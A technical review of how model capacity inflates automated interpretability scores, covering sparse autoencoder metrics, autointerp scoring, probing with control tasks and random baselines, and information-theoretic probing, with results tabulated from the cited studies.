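# Capacity Confounds in Automated Scores of Interpretability and Feature Quality

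## What the scores measure and where capacity enters

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how their internal computations produce their outputs. A large language model has too many internal parts for people to check by hand, so researchers grade interpretability methods with automatic scores. Some scores measure how accurately a simple classifier can read a property out of the network. Others measure how closely a learned dictionary can rebuild the network's internal states, or how well a written description of an internal feature predicts when that feature responds. Researchers use small differences in these scores to argue for new methods because, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check a method's output against them directly.

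Every score depends on components that have some capacity, meaning how much they can fit or represent. Capacity grows with width, flexibility and the number of parameters. A capacity confound is a rise in a score that comes from greater capacity and not from a better explanation of the network under study. The term "subject model" refers to that network, as distinct from the other models used in grading.

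### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Successive layers then update the vector, and the numbers at any point along the way are the model's activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the main channel between layers is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after a given layer as the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added to it. A trace of the token's identity can therefore persist deep into the network, whatever the layers compute.

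A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Researchers once hoped to interpret networks neuron by neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts must share neurons. Researchers then turned to features, which are often directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Most of the scores below test only whether the activity predicts the concept.

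A probe is the simplest tool for finding such information. Researchers run labelled text through the subject model, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from them. The label might be a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a review. The score is the classifier's accuracy on held-out text. High accuracy shows that the classifier can recover the property from the activations, but not whether the subject model uses it.

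### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none: it rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that the directions match the network's own features. For an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates, an encoder computes $m$ numbers and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

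ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry $j$ in the dictionary is a latent. It has a direction $d_j$, which is a column of the decoder matrix, and an activation pattern, which is the values $z_j$ it takes across a body of text. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE supplies and what the network contains.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

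The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that without the second term, an SAE could memorise its training data without separating anything. Researchers want few active latents, but the derivative of their count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, and the sum is used instead. TopK SAEs don't need this substitute because they keep only the $k$ largest values.

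Dictionary width is the number of latents, $m$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input token. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the activation vector, and L0 values ranged from 80 to 320. At an L0 of 160, roughly one latent in 460 fires on a given token.

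Explained variance is the usual measure of reconstruction:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2\right]}$$

An SAE scores 0 if it does no better than always outputting the average activation, and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. The formula weights all directions equally, including those that later layers don't use.

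Loss recovered looks at the subject model's predictions instead. Researchers run the model on the same text three times: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. Each time they record the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token. In the form that *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\mathrm{zero}} - CE_{\mathrm{rec}}}{CE_{\mathrm{zero}} - CE_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

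A loss recovered score of 1 means that the model predicts as well from reconstructions as from its own activations, and 0 means that it predicts no better than if the activations were replaced with zeros. Zeros are an easy baseline to beat. In a hypothetical example where the loss is 2.5 for the untouched model, 2.9 with reconstructions and 10.5 with zeros, loss recovered is 7.6 divided by 8, or 0.95. That score looks close to perfect even though the 0.4 rise in loss increases the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by about 50%.

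### Scoring a latent by its description

Neither measure shows whether a person could make sense of a single latent. To test this, researchers use automated interpretability, or autointerp. A language model writes a description of the latent, and the same or another model then tries to predict the latent's behaviour from that description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline that much later work follows.

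They first run the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they then pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens where it was active, mark the activating tokens, list the strength of each activation, and give the snippets to an explaining model, Llama 3.1 70B. It returns a short description, such as "words for positions in American football". A scoring model receives this description and a test set of snippets. For their comparisons, they used 100 snippets that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. Finally, they compare the scoring model's predictions with the latent's recorded activations.

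Three versions of the prediction task are in common use.

In simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, and chance is 0. Paulo and colleagues measured a median score of −0.02 for random descriptions.

The detection task is only to predict whether a whole snippet activates the latent. With equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Random descriptions scored 0.51.

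Fuzzing marks some tokens in each snippet, and the scoring model judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. Chance is again 0.5, and random descriptions scored 0.51. Some studies report detection and fuzzing as AUROC, the probability that the scoring model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance for AUROC is also 0.5.

The three scores can differ sharply for the same description. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because telling a marked link from a marked non-link is easy. It scored 0.19 on simulation, which required the scoring model to identify which parts of the link activated the latent. The description of another latent, for linking verbs, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it gave the right kind of token but not the contexts in which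 the latent was active. Still, the scores follow human opinion fairly well. People's ratings of how well descriptions fitted the text had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

The chance level also depends on the make-up of the test set. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of SAE evaluations, adapted detection to a test of 14 sequences per latent: ten random ones, two that activate the latent most strongly, and two drawn in proportion to activation strength. The score is accuracy, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines as the fraction of sequences in the test that the scoring model classifies correctly.

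If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a scoring model that always answered "no" would be right 10 times out of 14, for a score of 0.71. Chanin measured an average of 0.84 on a standard public SAE with this benchmark, which is 0.34 above a coin toss but only 0.13 above a constant "no".

The choice of positive examples also affects the score. Early simulation scores combined the most strongly activating snippets with random ones. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, recomputed their scores on random snippets alone and got significantly lower values, though their SAE latents still beat the baselines.

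Sparse probing works in the opposite direction, from a known concept to the latents. In SAEBench, researchers encode labelled texts with the SAE, average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, and pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They then train a logistic regression on only those $k$ latents and report its accuracy on new texts. With $k = 1$, the test measures how well a single latent tracks the concept. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography or the programming language of a file, and compared the accuracy with that of a probe on the same number of raw residual-stream coordinates. This baseline had an accuracy of 0.65 at the layer of Gemma-2-2B they studied most, and all their SAEs did significantly better.

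### Four places where capacity enters

The subject model is one place where capacity enters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Fuzzing scores rose with model size in both trained networks and networks with random weights. Model size alone may not explain the rise, because Heap and colleagues kept the dictionary at 64 times the width of the activation vector, so it grew with the model. They suspect that the wider dictionary raised the scores, because when there are more latents, each covers less, and a narrow latent is easier to classify.

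Dictionary width affects scores even when the subject model stays fixed. On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.73 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.76 for one with 131,000. Width also affects reconstruction. In the limiting case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would have one latent for each activation vector that ever occurs, making it a lookup table that explains nothing. A wider dictionary can also inflate sparse probing scores, because the selection step has more latents that could match by chance.

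In probing, the relevant capacity is the classifier's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. A flexible enough probe can compute a property that the subject model never computed, if the activations contain the information needed to compute it. The same is true of an alignment map, a learned function that matches a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. If the map can be any function, it can carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to pass on the input.

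Finally, capacity enters through the models that explain and score the latents. When Paulo and colleagues changed the explaining model from Llama 8B to Llama 70B, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.70 to 0.76. It rose by the same amount when they kept the descriptions fixed and made the same change to the scoring model. The latents were the same in both cases. This shift is twice as large as the one they found between the narrow and the wide dictionary, so comparing scores across papers that used different graders could easily reverse the order of two SAEs. The effect levels off with stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as Llama 70B on fuzzing in either role, as did descriptions written by people. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the phrasing of descriptions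 together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE architecture did.

Some gains from size may still be real. A wider dictionary may separate two concepts that a narrower one had merged, and a stronger explaining model may detect a pattern that a weaker one missed. The score rises whether or not the gain is real, so a higher score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### A latent that fires on "span"

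A description can score well and still offer little insight. Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires only on the token "span", always at about the same strength. The explaining model receives 40 snippets with "span" marked in each and writes "the word 'span'". This description is true, so its simulation, detection and fuzzing scores are all close to perfect.

A latent that fires on a single token reveals very little about the network. The token's identity was in the input, and the embedding carries it into the residual stream before the first layer. Someone without access to the model could predict the latent's behaviour equally well by searching the text for that token. A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries has room for many such latents, and each one raises the average score. Heap and colleagues remark that a significant proportion of SAE latents fire on only one token or a handful,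 and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that more specific features generally get higher interpretation scores.

A latent might instead fire on "span" only in web-page code, where it is the name of a formatting tag, and not when a bridge spans a river. This latent would be more interesting, since the network must have used the context to tell the two apart. But if the explaining model still writes "the word 'span'", the score hardly changes. If "span" makes up one token in 50,000, and the negative examples are a hundred random snippets of 32 tokens, the word will be absent from them in about fifteen test sets out of sixteen. In those sets, the explanation loses no points for omitting the context. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cannot show whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in a particular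 context. They expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific.

### What a control can randomise

Controls address the confound by deliberately breaking one link in the chain and measuring how much of the score remains. Researchers have randomised four things.

| Randomised part | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Train the probe on randomly assigned labels, or give a latent a random description | How much can the probe or the scoring model achieve without any real link to the property? |
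| Network weights | Repeat the whole analysis on a subject model with random weights | How much of the score requires a network that has learned something? |
| Inputs | Replace a token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurs | How much of the score comes from regularities in the text? |
| Dictionary | Hold the SAE's encoder or decoder at, or near, random values and train the rest | How much of the score depends on what the SAE has learned? |

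Hewitt and Liang used the term "control task" for a task with random labels, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Researchers still use this method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, reports selectivity for every probe, with AUROC in place of accuracy. Heap and colleagues randomised both weights and inputs, and Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary.

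The "span" latent shows that one control cannot substitute for another. Swapping in another latent's description drops its score to chance, so it passes that test. Replacing the embeddings with fresh noise also lowers the score, because "span" no longer has a vector of its own for the latent to detect. Randomizing the weights would leave the score unchanged, because each token still enters the network with its own fixed embedding, the residual stream still carries that embedding forward, and an SAE trained on the result can still learn a latent for "span". A frozen random decoder might not lower the score either, because the encoder could still learn to single out the token, even though the latent's direction would be arbitrary.

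## Probes tested on random labels and untrained encoders, 2018–2019

In 2018 and 2019, many researchers used probes to test whether networks trained on raw text had learned grammar. They probed encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence, or each word in it, into vectors. A typical encoder was ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state. ELMo reads in both directions, so its vector for a word can reflect the words on either side.

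### Why high accuracy looked like knowledge

The argument for probing depends on keeping the encoder's weights fixed. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to predict ten properties of a sentence from its vector, such as the tense of the main verb. Because the encoder was frozen, it learned nothing about tense from the labels. If the classifier then succeeded on new sentences, they reasoned, the encoder must already store tense in a readable form. No target verb appeared in the same form in both the training and the test sentences, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising a list of past-tense verbs.

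Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, strengthened the argument by giving the probe only the vectors for the words in question, such as a verb and its subject, and having it predict the relation between them. Such labels usually depend on the rest of the sentence, so a successful probe must get that context from the vectors. The baseline was the same probe run on word vectors that ignore context. On labelling grammatical dependencies, ELMo's vectors raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 80.4 to 93.9. On two tests of finer aspects of meaning, such as whether a participant in an event was aware of it, the gain was only one to five points. They concluded that models such as ELMo encode syntax more than higher-level semantics.

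Two of their other checks complicate this. When they replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices, the probe still beat the context-free baseline, and the learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of ELMo's total gain. When they gave the baseline probe access to one neighbouring word on each side, it closed 72% of the gap to the full model. A probe with access to adjacent words could therefore account for much of the apparent knowledge of sentence structure.

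A flexible probe can learn to predict the property itself, so high probe accuracy does not show that the encoder has learned it. In a 2019 blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt points out that we don't say a camera has learned to classify images just because a neural network can classify its photographs.

The same post gives a toy example in which a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and an encoder emits two symbols, M and N. The symbols correspond roughly to the parts of speech but don't distinguish R from S, so a probe given only the symbols will fail to separate those two. Real vectors also encode the identity of the word. A probe that can decode it will learn from the labels which words are R and which are S, and its accuracy will rise enough to hide the encoder's failure.

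Researchers disagreed about whether to respond by allowing only simple probes, because a network may well store a property in a form that no linear classifier can read. Because of this possibility, Conneau and colleagues built training sets of 100,000 sentences per task so that they could train large multi-layer classifiers.

### Encoders with no training

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared training objectives by training LSTM encoders of similar design on language modelling, English–German translation, predicting the next sentence, and reproducing the input. They used 1 million to 63 million training sentences. As a baseline, they included an untrained LSTM with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1.

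The probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Its two tasks were part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and supertagging. Supertagging assigns each word one of 1,327 detailed categories describing how the word combines with its neighbours, so it depends more on sentence structure. Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on all of the roughly 40,000 labelled sentences, then on 10% and 1%. They also recorded the accuracy of a lookup rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

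| Task | Share of probe training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Bidirectional language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertagging | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertagging | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertagging | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

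*Accuracy in per cent. The language model is the one trained on 63 million sentences. For both encoders the figure comes from the better LSTM layer, and for the untrained one from the better of two random draws.*

When the probes were trained on all the labels, the untrained network came within about three points of the language model on parts of speech and eight on supertags. Its gain over the lookup rule was more than half the language model's gain on each task. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network fell below the lookup rule on both tasks, while the language model lost only two points on parts of speech and nine on supertags.

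The amount of labelled data used to train the probe could reverse the ranking of encoders. When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained encoder scored 93.8 on parts of speech, higher than every encoder trained to reproduce its input, the best of which scored 93.1. With 1% of the labels, the untrained encoder scored 74.5, while the first layer of each of those trained encoders scored between 78.7 and 82.3.

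Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on untrained LSTMs were memorising tags. An untrained LSTM still mixes the words of a sentence into its state, so a probe trained on plenty of labels can identify the nearby words and memorise the tags that go with each combination. With few labels, the training data contains too few combinations for this to work. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word several positions away from a given state, choosing among about a thousand words. Probes on the untrained encoders did better than probes on any of the trained ones.

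That result favours the trained encoders. Neighbouring words are harder to recover from them, yet these encoders support better tagging, so their advantage must come from something other than a better record of the input. The result doesn't show how much of a probe's 97% accuracy on a trained encoder comes from the encoder and how much from the probe's own memorising. Using a random network changes the representation but not the probe, so it doesn't directly measure what the probe can do by itself.

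### One random label for each word

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained encoder and changed the labels. For their control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each distinct word (a "type"), and every occurrence of that word (a "token") carried the same tag in both the training and test text. For example, "dog" might be labeled a preposition wherever it occurred, and "the" a past-tense verb. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the mix of labels stayed close to that of the original task.

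Because these labels are random, no encoder can have learned them beforehand, and the probe has to memorise each word's label separately. The encoder's output only has to identify the word. Control accuracy has a ceiling because even a perfect memoriser would be right only on test tokens whose type occurred in training, and would do no better than chance on the rest.

A probe has high selectivity when it is much more accurate on the real labels than on the arbitrary labels of the control task. When selectivity is near zero, the probe could have reached its score by memorising words, though the small gap doesn't prove that it did.

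The second linguistic task was dependency edge prediction, which means identifying the word in the sentence that each word grammatically depends on. For the random-label version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Fixed random positions would not have made sense because sentences differ in length.

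They ran both tasks on the first LSTM layer of ELMo, with the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of newspaper text. For parts of speech, the linear probe and the MLP with one hidden layer compute

$$\text{linear: } \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b), \qquad \text{MLP: } \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The counterpart of the linear probe for dependencies is bilinear: it scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$ by $h_j^\top A h_i$. The MLPs had 1,000 units per hidden layer by default.

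| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
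| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

*The accuracy columns and the first selectivity column use default settings. "After tuning" means one setting per probe that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high accuracy and high selectivity together.*

On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe scores 97.2% and the one-layer MLP 97.3%, so a researcher comparing accuracy alone might choose the MLP. On random labels, the linear probe scores 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. The MLP can memorise an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so its part-of-speech accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe can memorise far fewer labels, so it must rely much more on regularities in the vectors to reach 97.2%, though 71.2% on random labels is still a lot of memorising for a linear classifier.

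Their sizes differ accordingly. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the MLP about 1.07 million.

When predicting dependencies, the one-layer MLP learned the random attachment rules slightly better than the real grammar. But the MLP probes were also clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real grammar, and after tuning, the two-layer MLP still led it by 92.8 to 91.0. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that ELMo encodes some information about syntax trees that a bilinear function can't extract, and that a researcher who always picks the most selective probe would miss.

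Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten MLP probes and ten linear probes. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the distinction is subtle. The linear probes were better at names like "Environmental Systems Co.", in which the treebank tags "Systems" as a singular proper noun but the MLPs often tagged it as plural. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP detects "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and combines them into a category that the encoder itself may not represent. If so, the effect in the toy example also occurs in a real model, but they did not test this further.

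### Which limits on the probe worked

Shrinking the probe worked best. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 97.2, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. They similarly limited the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so the probe could use only ten directions in the vector, and its selectivity reached 33.0. For dependencies, 50 hidden units worked better. Probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, had far more capacity than the tasks required.

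However, the number of weights alone does not determine how much a probe memorises. The rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with 10 hidden units each have about 10,700 weights, but the MLP scored 80.6 on the control task and the linear probe scored 64.0. The ReLU between the MLP's two matrices added more than 16 points.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also raised selectivity, especially on dependencies, but only at particular strengths that could not be predicted. Training on fewer sentences raised it for parts of speech, in keeping with Zhang and Bowman's results, since general rules take fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary facts. On dependencies, it reduced accuracy too much.

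Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did little for the MLPs or reduced their selectivity. At the rate of 0.4 shown in the table, selectivity fell for three of the four MLP entries but rose from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear probe. (Hewitt and Liang's discussion gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without regularisation, but their table lists it under dropout.) Stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probes and helped the dependency MLPs somewhat.

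Dropout and early stopping are remedies for overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Memorised word labels still work on the test text because the same words appear there with the same labels, so neither a held-out test set nor a smaller gap between training and test accuracy reveals the memorisation.

### ELMo's layers compared again

Several groups had found that probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and also measured selectivity. They included an untrained LSTM applied to ELMo's context-free word vectors as well.

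| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the second layer scores 0.6 points lower than the first on accuracy but 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes use this. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so the first layer's small lead in accuracy could come from that rather than from a better representation of grammar.

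MLP probes tag parts of speech slightly less accurately from ELMo's second layer (97.0%) than from an untrained network (97.1%), so accuracy alone gives no sign that training taught the layer anything about parts of speech. But the probes are much worse at memorising words from the second layer, so to tag almost equally well they must be using something the layer learned in training.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the selectivity gap suggests. The second layer is more selective only because the linear probe's accuracy on the control task drops from 71.2 on the first layer to 65.2 on the second; its accuracy on the real task also drops. A layer could gain selectivity just by discarding word identity, without representing grammar any better. The pattern also doesn't hold for dependencies, where the bilinear probe was about equally selective on both layers (6.7 and 6.2) and five points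 more accurate on the first. Hewitt writes in the blog post that the result is consistent with the word-identity explanation and "merely reopens the question". From 2020, other researchers objected on information-theoretic grounds to preferring weaker probes at all.

### Control tasks in later use

Researchers later applied control tasks to transformers with little change. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used one as a preliminary check on an MLP probe for RoBERTa, a transformer encoder. The probe scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on random labels. They judged the 33-point difference, called selectivity, high enough to proceed with their main experiments.

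Selectivity was the main result of Aduah and Meyer's *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). They probed every layer of seven language models in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. Some of the models cover about a hundred languages, and others were trained on African languages or adapted to them. The part-of-speech labels came from MasakhaPOS, a dataset for African languages. For the control task, Aduah and Meyer followed Hewitt and Liang and assigned each word one random tag, drawn in proportion to real tag frequencies. Their probe was an MLP with 50 hidden units, a compromise between a linear probe and the large networks of 2018.

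Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell slightly at the end. At each model's best layer, it ranged from 31 to 43 points for isiXhosa, from −1 to 8 for Igbo, and from 10 to 28 for the other four languages. Adapting a model to African languages usually raised selectivity. The large version of XLM-R, a model for 100 languages, scored 19.1 on Swahili and 14.5 on Hausa, while its adapted counterpart, AfroXLMR, scored 21.8 and 16.6.

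Larger models also tended to score higher. The 550-million-parameter version of XLM-R had higher selectivity than the 270-million-parameter version in five of the six languages, and the same comparison for AfroXLMR favoured the larger version in all six. However, AfroLM, with 264 million parameters, had the highest selectivity of all seven models in four languages. Subtracting control accuracy adjusts for the probe's ability to memorise, but it does not remove the effect of the subject model's size.

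Comparisons between languages need more caution than comparisons between models. IsiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so a test text is likely to contain many word forms that never occurred in training. The probe can only guess the random labels for those words, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity regardless of what the model has learned. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low Igbo figures to the scarcity of related languages in the training data. That may partly explain them, but AfriBERTa, which was trained on Igbo, had the lowest score of all, −0.8.

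Control tasks also do not suit every kind of label. The name of a person or place can span several words, and the topic of a news article belongs to no particular word, so there is no obvious way to assign one random label per word type. For these labels, Aduah and Meyer returned to untrained networks. For names, they re-initialised each of the seven models with random weights, trained a probe on the result, and subtracted its score from that of the trained model. At their best layers, the trained models scored 38 to 80 F1 points higher. For topics, they compared each model with an untrained LSTM whose outputs they averaged over the text. Most layers scored well above the LSTM, but in Luganda some scored below it.

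## Measuring what a probe costs, 2020–2022

Control tasks gave researchers a reason to prefer weaker probes, because a probe that cannot memorise random labels has to rely on the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected this reasoning in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argued that researchers who want to find out how much information a representation holds about a property should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is.

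### The case for the most accurate probe

Their measure of information is the mutual information between a tag $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the representation. Nobody can compute the second term directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the tags given the vectors. A probe $q$ gives an estimate. Its average loss on new text is the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the difference between its predictions and the true probabilities $p$:

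$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The penalty is never negative, so a probe can only underestimate the information, and a better probe underestimates it less. On this view, a probe that has "learned the task" is simply a good estimator. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned it, and Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy.

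The data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a piece of data can add information about anything else, poses a fundamental problem for probing. BERT, a transformer encoder, computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors cannot hold more information about grammar than the sentence does. They also hold no less, because two different sentences almost never produce identical vectors, and so the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far sentences determine their grammatical tags, which is a fact about language. It would return the same figure for any encoder that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not.

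Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. Where a control task changes the labels, their control function $c$ changes the representation: it replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the same word. The difference is the information gain:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

To estimate it, they trained one probe on each kind of vector and subtracted the losses. They compared multilingual BERT in eleven languages with two sets of context-free vectors: fastText, which learns word vectors from raw text, and one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the best.

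| Task and language | $H(T)$ | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Part of speech, Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
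| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

*All figures in bits. Some gains differ from the subtraction by 0.01 because of rounding.*

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and by at most 9% of the tag entropy. It beat fastText on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, in all eleven languages, by at most 12%.

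The negative gains are impossible in theory, since discarding context cannot add information. They arose because the training sets were finite and the probes trained on BERT's vectors fell further short of a perfect probe than those trained on fastText's. The estimates therefore reflected both how much information the vectors contained and how hard it was to learn. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called on others to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

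They also objected to control tasks directly. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task lacks the ambiguity of real language. The ideal solver is a lookup table with no learned parameters, and a researcher who maximises selectivity will choose probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since speakers of a language also have to memorise its words. This is a good defence of memorisation in the encoder, but in a control task the probe does the memorising.

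### Information that a limited probe can use

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) used the same algebra to defend the original question. A probe's loss equals $H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits well. Zhu and Rudzicz also derived nearly identical errors for selectivity and information gain when both use cross-entropy, and predicted that the two would favour the same probes. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These correlations are close to zero, so the choice of criterion matters a great deal in practice. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless describe the agreement as high, because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion correlated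 no better (0.06 to 0.18).

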